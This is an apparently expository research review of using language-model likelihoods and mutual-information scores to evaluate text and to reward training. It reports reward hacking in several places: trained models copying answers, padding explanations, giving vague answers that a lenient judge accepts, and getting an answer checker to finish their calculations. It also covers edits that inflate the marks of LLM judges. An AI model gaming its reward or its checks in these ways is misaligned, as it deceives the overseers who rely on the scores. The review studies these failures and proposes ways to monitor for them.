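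Rephrasing 300 restaurant reviews barely changed their GEM scores, which rose by 0.02 with GPT-4o and 0.01 with Llama 3.1. The judge's grades rose by 0.30 and 0.45, respectively.

### Surface patterns and a "same source?" question

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, tested a score that does not use token probabilities. It estimates *total-variation mutual information*, which adds up the differences between how often each pair of texts occurs and how often it would occur if the texts were unrelated:

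$$I_{\mathrm{TV}}(X;Y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{x,y} \big|\,p(x,y) - p(x)\,p(y)\,\big|.$$

$I_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is 0 for unrelated texts and never exceeds 1. The data-processing inequality holds for it too. It can be interpreted as a guessing game in which a language model, the *critic*, classifies whether two texts respond to the same source. If the critic correctly labels 90% of the real pairs and 80% of the shuffled ones, the score is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. The best possible critic would reach $I_{\mathrm{TV}}$ and any worse critic would score lower, so apart from sampling noise the estimate is never too high.

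The main experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the critic and, with a different prompt, as an LLM judge of quality. The log-probability score was a difference, like GEM's, but it was computed with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, so the results are not direct evidence about small scorers.

GPT-4o-mini also summarized 200 Reddit posts under about 30 different instructions, some for faithful summaries and others for distorted or careless ones. Robertson and Koyejo then altered the summaries in four ways that left the wording readable. They changed the case of every fifth character, changed the formatting and inserted short tags, added a fixed row of X's, or inserted markers at regular intervals. The AUC in the table is the chance that a pair of faithful summaries scores higher than a pair in which one is distorted or careless.

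| Attack | Change in log-probability score | AUC, log-probability | AUC, "same source?" | AUC, judge with the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Changed case | −0.03 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Formatting and tags | +0.46 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Row of X's | +0.20 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Regular markers | +0.21 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.54 |

The log-probability score rose by an average of 0.21 in its own units, and its AUC fell to between 0.55 and 0.62. The AUC for the "same source?" question stayed at or above 0.71.

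Shared tags can raise a log-probability score a lot. Six random hexadecimal characters have a surprisal of about 24 bits the first time they appear, but almost none when the scorer can copy them from the other text. If the attacker derives the tag from the post, the tag identifies the post, so even true mutual information can rise. A row of X's that appears in every text contains no information, but a frozen scorer assigns it a low probability when computing the baseline, so a candidate with the same row seems to help predict the text. The baseline error in the formula above cancels only if the reference stays the same.

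The "same source?" score also rose under all four attacks, by 0.03 to 0.11, although the smallest increase was within the margin of error. The score still distinguished good summaries from bad ones. None of the attacks raised the judge's scores on average, but two of them made it noticeably less accurate.

These attacks covered one dataset. The two information scores also used different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the question. The question worked poorly on peer reviews even without an attack, with an AUC of 0.54.

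Telling sources apart is also different from checking facts. Robertson and Koyejo's test on news articles included summaries with invented hints of a conspiracy. A judge that had not seen the article gave these an average score of 0.78, compared with 0.12 for the human-written summaries. The "same source?" scores were 0.62 and 0.64 respectively, so the invented hints made almost no difference. Length may explain part of the judge's preference, since the human summaries were less than half as long as the model's faithful ones.

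### A comparison on seven datasets

The broadest test so far is the 2026 comparison, which covers peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. Xu and colleagues again used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as GEM's scorer. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model whose size is not public, rewrote the texts and answered the yes/no questions.

They also introduced a statement-level score. Haiku first breaks the reference into $K$ separate claims, then says for each one whether the candidate supports it. It does the same with references from four other tasks. If $r(x, y)$ is the share of the claims in $y$ that the candidate $x$ supports, the score is

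$$S(x) = r(x, y) - \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} r(x, y_j^-),$$

where the $y_j^-$ are the unrelated references. A specific review might support 6 of 10 claims in the right reference and 1 in 10 elsewhere, for a score of 0.5. A generic review that supports 4 in 10 everywhere scores 0.

The table shows the number of failures in 30 manipulation tests and 37 degradation tests. The last column gives the range of rank correlations with human ratings on the four datasets that include those ratings.

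| Score | Manipulations that raised it (of 30) | Degradations it missed (of 37) | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEM, 8-billion-parameter scorer | 7 | 5 | 0.11 to 0.48 |
| "Same source?", whole text | 0 | 15 | 0.04 to 0.29 |
| Statement-level yes/no | 0 | 3 | 0.20 to 0.47 |
| Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18 | 4 | 0.30 to 0.62 |
| Judge: GPT-5 mini | 19 | 5 | 0.26 to 0.63 |
| Judge: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 5 | 0.32 to 0.57 |
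| Judge: GPT-4o-mini | 26 | 10 | 0.21 to 0.53 |

On every dataset with ratings, an LLM judge agreed best with people, yet most of the manipulations raised the judges' marks, some by a large amount. Making reviews more favourable raised GPT-4o-mini's marks by 1.09 to 1.74 standard deviations on the three peer-review datasets. The choice of question matters. Haiku failed 20 tests as a judge and none when it answered yes/no questions about shared content.

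All seven of GEM's failures were on peer reviews, five of them on reviews from ICLR 2026. The increases were mostly small. Rephrasing the ICLR 2026 reviews raised GEM by 0.07 ± 0.05, compared with 0.25 ± 0.09 for the Sonnet judge and 0.17 ± 0.10 for GPT-5 mini. In 2024, rephrasing had lowered GEM slightly. Xu and colleagues think the difference arose because the new instructions let the model reorganise the review, which may have made it easier to match with the reference. That fits the argument about limited scorers, but they had also replaced GPT-4o with Haiku for the rewriting step, and the 2024 results show that this step can determine whether GEM passes.

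The zeros in the table are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear. On one set of student reviews, empty filler raised GEM by 0.06 ± 0.05, the statement-level score by 0.05 ± 0.06 and the whole-text score by 0.05 ± 0.14. Only the GEM increase counts as a failure, although the three estimates are almost the same. The whole-text score is also insensitive, since cutting medical answers to about a tenth of their length raised it by 0.34. There is better evidence that the statement-level score is robust, because it also missed the fewest degradations.

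One of the degradations may have been unfair to the judges. It replaced each answer with one that Haiku wrote from the question alone. On medical questions, this raised the scores from the Sonnet judge and GPT-5 mini by more than a standard deviation. Xu and colleagues count this as rewarding a superficial answer, but Haiku is a capable model and its answers may have been better than the originals.

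The most robust method relied on a commercial model to split references into claims and judge them. None of these studies tested whether an 8-billion-parameter model could do this reliably, so they offer limited guidance to anyone who has only a small open model.

### Why bounded measures are easier to certify

Shannon's mutual information has no upper limit, while total-variation mutual information stops at 1. This matters to anyone who wants a guarantee that two sources share at least a certain amount of information. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered every method that turns $N$ pairs of samples into a lower bound that is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever distribution the samples come from. They proved that, for $N$ of at least 50, such a bound will almost always be no higher than

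$$2 \ln N + 5 \text{ nats}.$$

With 300 pairs, the limit is about 16 nats. To certify 100 nats, one would need more than $10^{20}$ pairs.

The reason is similar to the birthday problem, in which two people in a fairly small group are likely to share a birthday. If $N$ samples contain no repeats, they could come from an endless supply of different texts, but they could also come from a finite list with several times $N^2$ entries, where repeats are unlikely too. A source with only $M$ possible texts has an entropy of at most $\ln M$, which also limits its mutual information with anything else. A conservative method must allow for the finite list, so it can never certify much more than $\ln N^2 = 2 \ln N$.

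Robertson and Koyejo extended this argument to a family of measures, each defined by a convex function $f$. With $M = 2kN^2$, where a larger $k$ makes the result hold with higher probability, the highest value that anyone can certify is

$$\frac{1}{M} f(M) + \left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right) f(0).$$

Shannon's measure has $f(t) = t \ln t$, which gives a limit of $\ln M$. Total variation has $f(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}|t - 1|$, which gives a limit of $1 - 1/M$. If $N$ is 100 and $k$ is 20, the limits are 12.9 nats and 0.999998. With 10,000 pairs, the Shannon limit rises to only 22.1 nats, and the total variation limit barely changes because it was already close to its maximum of 1.

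A method may not reach a high limit, but for total variation, simple counting comes close if the critic is good. Suppose a critic recognises 90% of 400 real pairs and rejects 80% of 400 shuffled ones. The estimate is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7, with a standard error of 0.025, so the true total variation is very likely above 0.65. This calculation makes no assumptions about how people write.

The theorem covers methods that must work for any distribution and that use only information about which samples repeat. A language model has a great deal of prior knowledge about text, so the theorem does not show that GEM's estimates are wrong. McAllester and Stratos themselves recommend estimating large mutual information as the difference between two cross-entropies, as GEM does. This estimate can be too high or too low, so it comes without a guarantee. The theorem does not predict which edits will raise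 a score.

A bounded measure hardly distinguishes a good review from an excellent one once a critic can nearly always tell which paper a review is about, because the score is already close to 1. This is probably why the whole-text score missed so many degradations, since half a review is usually enough to identify the paper. Counting supported claims gives a more gradual scale.

### Attacks that remain untested

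All three studies used edits chosen in advance. Someone who wants a high score can generate many versions of a text, score them all and keep the best. Suppose harmless rewrites of a review vary in score with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the standardised scale. The rewrites would gain nothing on average, but the best of 100 would typically gain about 0.5, far more than any rephrasing gained under GEM. A small frozen scorer makes this search easy because anyone can download it and run it as often as they like. The attacker would still have to guess what the reference contains. If the attacker can see it, the data-processing inequality no longer applies. Xu and colleagues did not test the score against an adversary who searches for weaknesses, and they leave this to future work.

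The other gap is that accurate but useless detail could raise the score. A reviewer could list every dataset, equation number and parameter setting in a paper without judging any of it. The inequality does not rule out a gain here, because the reviewer has added information from the paper that the reference may share. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that this could raise their score while making the text worse for readers, but they did not test it. GEM's rewriting step should remove some of this detail, since it leaves out topics and methods. The statement-level score neither rewards nor penalizes details that the reference does not mention. A review with fifty specific objections, most of them trivial, could therefore match more of the reference's claims than a review with only the three that mattered.

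## Using the score to select outputs or train a model

Picking outputs by their score, or training a generator to raise it, favours both good texts and texts that the scorer overrates. Because the scorer is frozen, texts that exploit the same error will keep getting inflated scores.

### How the score and quality come apart

*Best-of-n selection* draws n texts from a generator and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the generator. In reinforcement learning, the generator produces several texts for each prompt, and training adjusts its weights to make the higher-scoring texts more likely.

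Suppose one sampled text in 1,000 is a loop of repeated phrases that the scorer rates above any real answer. The highest-scoring of 10 samples will be a loop about 1% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 about 63% of the time. Drawing more samples at first improves the choice among real answers, but eventually the selected text is usually a loop.

Best-of-n selection raises the probability of any text by at most a factor of n, so a small n limits the damage from a flawed score. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, so developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. If $r$ is a text's reward and $w$ is the weight of the penalty, ideal training would multiply the text's original probability by $e^{r/w}$ and then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. With a weight of 0.1, if one text's reward is 1 higher than another's, training multiplies the ratio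 of their probabilities by about 22,000 in favor of the higher-reward text.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how the two kinds of optimisation go wrong in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). A reward model, which is a language model trained to rate answers, stood in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings and optimised a generator against those. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the "true" score rose, levelled off and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised outputs and the original ones. The gain in true score was close to

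$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha' - \beta' \ln d),$$

where the constants depend on the scorer. Best-of-n selection has a divergence of about $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ nats. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, the true score would peak at about n = 150 and return to its starting point at about n = 24 million.

Larger scorers delayed the decline, and penalizing movement away from the original model worked much like stopping early. The constants do not apply to a frozen language model not trained on ratings, but the same kind of decline can occur. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) cites a later proof by Huang and colleagues that selecting outputs with an imperfect reward model can fail in this way.

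### Selecting solutions by likelihood

Chegini and Feizi (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers*, used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write solutions to mathematics problems and a frozen 32-billion-parameter model to score them. The scorer, about 21 times the size of the generator, is not a small model. The score was the larger model's average log-probability per token.

Picking whole solutions this way became less accurate as the number of samples grew. On the MATH benchmark, accuracy fell from 55.8% with 8 samples to 52.6% with 32, while taking the most common answer improved from 56.6% to 63.0%. Chegini and Feizi attribute the drop to the large model scoring solutions only after the small model has already made its mistakes. That cannot be the whole explanation, since at least one of the 32 samples had the right answer 83.8% of the time. Length may also contribute, because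 the large model gave longer reasoning steps a higher average probability per token, and complete solutions differ in length.

Their method scores short pieces instead. The small model proposes several continuations of 20 tokens, the large model's probabilities decide which one to keep, and the process repeats. If $\bar{\ell}(c)$ is a model's average log-probability for a piece $c$, the two selection rules are

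$$S_{\text{likelihood}}(c) = \bar{\ell}_{\text{large}}(c), \qquad S_{\text{difference}}(c) = \bar{\ell}_{\text{large}}(c) - \bar{\ell}_{\text{small}}(c).$$

After the subtraction, a stock phrase adds little to the score if both models assign it high probability. The same is true in ScalingFilter, which compares two models on web pages. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with 32 candidates at each choice.

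| Method | GSM8K | MATH | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 55.6 | 52.8 | 19.1 |
| Most common of 32 answers | 79.7 | 63.0 | 26.1 |
| Whole solution with the highest likelihood | 80.7 | 52.6 | 21.3 |
| Pieces chosen by likelihood | 90.4 | 67.4 | 36.0 |
| Pieces chosen by difference | 92.5 | 68.8 | 39.0 |
| Steps chosen by a trained 72-billion-parameter reward model | 92.3 | 69.8 | 32.4 |
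| Large model alone | 94.8 | 78.0 | 50.0 |

Subtracting the small model's likelihood improved accuracy by an average of 2.8 points for this pair, and by 2.2 points for a 1-billion-parameter Llama with a 70-billion-parameter scorer. With a stronger 7-billion-parameter generator and a 72-billion-parameter scorer, the difference rule averaged 63.7% over five benchmarks, compared with 60.1% for choosing the most common answer.

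Choosing piece by piece optimises the score more strongly than choosing among 32 whole solutions. A 180-token solution takes nine choices, which together could raise its probability by a factor of up to $32^9$, or about 35 trillion. Yet accuracy mostly kept rising with the number of candidates. How soon a score stops being a reliable guide to accuracy therefore depends on where its errors lie as well as on how strongly it is optimised. Comparing pieces of equal length that follow the same beginning removes one large source of error.

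The practical benefit is less certain. The large model did better on its own in every column, so the reason to use it as a scorer would be to save computation. With 32 candidates, the large model has to process 32 tokens for each one it keeps. Chegini and Feizi tested only mathematics, and only scorers from the same family as the generator.

### Rewarding text that makes a known answer more likely

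For training, a common approach is to reward the generator when its text makes a known answer easier to predict. If $x$ is the question, $z$ the generator's reasoning and $y$ the known answer, the reward is

$$r(z) = \log q(y \mid x, z) - \log q(y \mid x).$$

This is the PMI of the reasoning and the answer, given the question. GEM-S has the same form, with a second review in place of the answer. Suppose ferries leave every 35 minutes from 6:10, and the question is when the fourth one leaves. The probabilities in this example are invented.

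| Text before the answer | Probability of "7:55" | Reward (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/64 | 0 |
| Correct working, up to the last step | 1/2 | 5 |
| Working with an arithmetic slip | 1/128 | −1 |
| Only "7:55" | 63/64 | 6 |

The reward doesn't require a program that checks answers, so it also works for tasks such as writing stories. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) uses a version called VR-CLI. A model reads a summary of a novel so far and a synopsis of the next chapter, then writes a detailed plan for that chapter. The reward depends on how much the plan lowers a frozen model's perplexity on the real chapter. A 2% drop is enough for the full reward. This is about 0.03 bits per token, or nearly 90 bits over a chapter of 3,000 tokens.

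Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, train a teacher model that sees both a problem and its solution and writes an explanation connecting them. The reward is higher when the explanation leads a separate student model to give the solution a higher probability. In Yu, Ji and colleagues' *RLPR* (2025), the model being trained scores its own reasoning by the average probability it gives to the tokens of the known answer. *NOVER* (2025) scores reasoning with a copy of the model being trained and updates the copy every 100 steps.

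| Method | Size of trained model | Scorer | Frozen? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VR-CLI | 3 or 7 billion | Copy of the starting model | Yes | Readers preferred the 7-billion version's chapters to the starting model's with an estimated probability of 76.5% |
| Reinforcement-learned teachers | 7 billion | Separate model of 7 billion | Yes | Students averaged 49.5% after training on its explanations, 46.6% with those of the much larger DeepSeek-R1 |
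| RLPR | 2 to 8 billion | The model itself | No | 53.6% on seven benchmarks for the 7-billion model, 52.6% with rule-based checking |
| NOVER | 3 or 7 billion | Copy of the model | No | 47.3% on seven datasets for the 7-billion model, 38.9% with ordinary fine-tuning |

None of these scorers was smaller than the model being trained, so the results do not show what happens when a large generator trains against a small frozen scorer. The closest evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who had people mark sampled answers to 100 questions as right or wrong. The probabilities from a 0.5-billion-parameter model separated right answers from wrong ones better than a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to do so. But the answers did not come from a generator trained to raise the small model's score.

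The story-writing result is encouraging but is based on 20 comparisons for each pair of methods. The trained model's chapters were about as long and as varied in vocabulary as the starting model's, so padding does not explain why readers preferred them. Across 60 comparisons, the drop in perplexity had a correlation of only 0.33 with readers' choices. Readers almost always preferred the real chapter to any generated one.

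Subtracting the baseline, $\log q(y \mid x)$, has no effect in many of these systems. They compare each text with others for the same question, subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation, so a baseline shared by the whole group cancels. *NOVER* leaves it out for this reason. Yu and colleagues subtract a baseline from the average probability and replace negative results with zero, so their baseline does not cancel. Removing it lowered accuracy on the TheoremQA benchmark from 55.4% to 52.7%.

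### Copied answers and padding

In the ferry example, stating the answer scores higher than working it out. A model that doesn't know the answer can only state it by guessing correctly, but the teacher in Cetin and colleagues' method has the solution in its prompt. The method therefore compares the teacher's probabilities at each token of the explanation with those of the student, which is given only the question, and lowers the reward when they differ too much. Starting the explanation with "7:55" would lower the reward because, without any earlier reasoning, the student would give that time a much lower probability than the teacher would.

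Without this penalty, the teacher learned to repeat the solution, and its explanations became much shorter. Students trained on them averaged 34.1%, down from 39.2% before any training. This is the clearest example here of a likelihood reward causing harm.

Averaging the penalty over all tokens also encouraged padding, because one difficult step counts for less in a longer explanation. Filler lowers perplexity for the same reason. Cetin and colleagues therefore added the largest difference at any single token to the penalty, and the lowest log-probability of any token in the solution to the reward. Without these two terms, explanations grew to almost twice the length of DeepSeek-R1's, and many steps only repeated others. The damage was smaller this time, and students still averaged 47.4%.

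A story plan can also raise the probability of the next chapter without being informative, for example by making the scorer assign a higher probability to fiction in general. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) adds a penalty to VR-CLI when a plan also raises the probability of a random chapter from another book. This should remove most of the reward for generic plans.

### Should the scorer change with the generator?

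*NOVER* gives a reason not to freeze the scorer. As the trained model's reasoning changes, a fixed copy of the original may become worse at judging it. Training failed in experiments that didn't update the copy. Some runs produced very long, garbled reasoning, while in others the reasoning shrank to almost nothing, such as a keyword naming the subject of the question. Updating the copy helped a good deal, but the garbled text still returned occasionally.

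The scoring formula may have contributed to the long outputs. If the reasoning has $|t|$ tokens and the known answer has an average surprisal of $\bar{s}$ nats per token, the method computes

$$P = \exp\!\left(\frac{\bar{s}}{1 + \ln |t|}\right),$$

and rewards low values. With $\bar{s} = 2$, lengthening the reasoning from 100 tokens to 1,000 lowers $P$ from 1.43 to 1.29 even if the answer becomes no more likely. *NOVER* describes the length factor as a correction for bias, but it favours padding. Stable training came only after adding a reward for reasoning that was both shorter and better than its rivals, and giving no reward at all to badly formatted texts.

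The two methods with frozen scorers, VR-CLI and reinforcement-learned teachers, still produced useful models. One difference may be the amount of training, since Cetin and colleagues trained their main teachers for 125 steps, while runs in *NOVER* could last 5,000. The evidence so far suggests that a frozen scorer can work for a short run, but does not show how long the scorer remains reliable.

A scorer that changes introduces a different problem. With a frozen scorer $q$, the only way to increase the reward is to write a better $z$, at least in the scorer's terms. Leaving out the baseline, the gradient that training follows is

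$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y \mid x, z)\, \nabla \log \pi(z \mid x)\big],$$

where $\pi$ stands for the model in training. If $\pi$ is also the scorer, the gradient has a second part:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x, z)\, \nabla \log \pi(z \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x, z)\big].$$

The added term trains the model directly on the known answer, as ordinary fine-tuning does, so the reward can rise even if the reasoning doesn't improve.

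Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared several rewards of this kind, always using the model being trained as the scorer. They tested the rewards on mathematics problems with short answers, and on proofs and general questions with long answers. Only the log-probability of the known answer worked well on all of them. On short answers, it did at least as well as rewarding correct answers. The plain probability failed on long answers because it is too close to zero. If a 200-token answer improves from 1 bit per token to 0.9, its probability rises about a million-fold, but only from $2^{-200}$ to $2^{-180}$. The log-probability rises by 20 bits, which is enough to guide training. *GeneralThinker* (2026) also uses the log-probability of the known answer under the current model.

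But although the method succeeded on long answers, the model's reasoning became very short early in training and never recovered. The model ended up about as good as one trained with ordinary fine-tuning. Rewarding longer reasoning kept it from shrinking but made the results worse. In this setting, the reward kept training the model on the answers but no longer taught it to reason.

Models can also learn to exploit an LLM judge that replaces likelihood as the reward. In a test on general questions in *NOVER*, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 20.7% to 3.8% after training with a lenient judge, because the model had learned to give vague answers that the judge accepted. Accuracy rose to 30.0% when the reward came from a model trained to check answers, and to 36.6% with the likelihood reward. The model being trained also exploited the answer checker by starting a calculation and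 prompting the checker to finish it, and the checker then gave credit for the result.

### Rewards made from probability ratios

Developers also turn a language model into a reward model by training it on pairs of better and worse answers. The reward for answer $y$ to question $x$ can be a log-probability ratio,

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training and $\beta$ is a constant. Alternatively, one can add a small layer that computes the reward from the model's internal representation of the answer. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared the two using six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

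The ratio was usually less accurate when they paraphrased or translated the answers, though it did as well or better on new subjects such as mathematics and code. They traced the weakness to the ratio's dependence on particular tokens. Raising the probability of "The ferry is late" does not necessarily raise the probability of "The ferry is behind schedule", and may even lower it. A layer that takes the model's internal representation as input can treat the two sentences alike if the model represents them similarly.

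Razin and colleagues also rule out another explanation, that the ratio is harder to learn because the model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to recognise routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Using the ratio, the model picked the correct route 99.3% of the time on new networks, slightly more often than with the added layer, but it produced no correct routes itself.

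A model can separate right from wrong answers by a margin $\delta$ without increasing the total probability of right answers by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 148, so the model would still almost never generate an answer that had an initial probability of one in a trillion.

This weakness matters most for scores based on the candidate's own tokens. The gain in a known answer's log-probability depends less on the candidate's wording, because the scored tokens stay the same. It still depends on the known answer's wording, so a correct answer worded differently can score too low.

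### Training without a known answer

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the known answer with one that a group of models produces. Three models, each with 1 to 2 billion parameters, answer a question in turn after seeing any earlier answers, and the last answer is used as the group's. Each of the earlier models then computes the PMI between its own answer and the last one. These scorers are small, but they are the same models being trained, so they are not frozen.

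Here PMI controls the size of the update instead of serving as a reward. An answer with a PMI of $r$ nats gets a training weight of $1/(1 + e^{r/3})$, so a PMI of 0 gives 0.5 and a PMI of 6 gives about 0.12. This weighting is meant to change a model less when it already agrees with the group. After five rounds, average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points.

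The reason this works is less clear. The paper describes the larger updates as corrections, but its loss trains each model to repeat its own answer, so the largest updates would reinforce the answers that agree least with the group. The improvement might come mainly from the last position, where a model trains on an answer it generated with the other answers as input. Feng and colleagues report that ordinary self-training does not explain the gains, and that the gains level off with repeated training. Because the training uses no outside answers, it can also reinforce mistakes the models share.

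### Monitoring a training run

The following procedure is for anyone who trains against a small frozen scorer. Parts of it have experimental support, and the rest is precaution.

1. **Hold out a second scorer.** Choose it before training, keep it out of the reward, and use it to score samples from each saved version of the generator. A model from another family is better than a larger one from the same family. A different kind of score is better still, such as the share of a reference's claims that the candidate supports, which Xu and colleagues found hard to inflate. The case for this step comes from Gao's experiments, where a separate "true" score revealed the decline. Those experiments did not use frozen language models.

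2. **Track length and diversity.** Record the average length, repetition within texts and similarity between texts. There is good evidence for watching length. Copying shortened the explanations in Cetin and colleagues' experiments and padding lengthened them, while both failures in *NOVER* showed up as sudden changes in length. Diversity has less direct support in these training studies, but without it one can miss a generator that writes nearly the same high-scoring text every time.

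3. **Penalise copied answers.** If the generator can see the reference, this step is essential, and it has the strongest evidence, since leaving it out made students worse than before training. One can penalise tokens that a reader of the question alone would find very improbable, as Cetin and colleagues did. Simply deleting any string that matches the answer before scoring would take less work, but it would miss paraphrases.

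4. **Read samples.** Read some of the highest-scoring texts from each saved version, and some chosen at random. The evidence for this is informal, but averages alone would not have revealed that a generator was getting the checker to finish its calculations.

5. **Stop when the two scorers diverge.** If the training score keeps rising while the second score falls over several saved versions, return to the version where the second score was highest. Gao's curves support stopping early, though they provide no threshold for a new scorer. The two scorers may also share a weakness, as GPT-2 Large and Gemma 2 9B did with repetitive text, so people should rate a sample from time to time even while the scorers agree.
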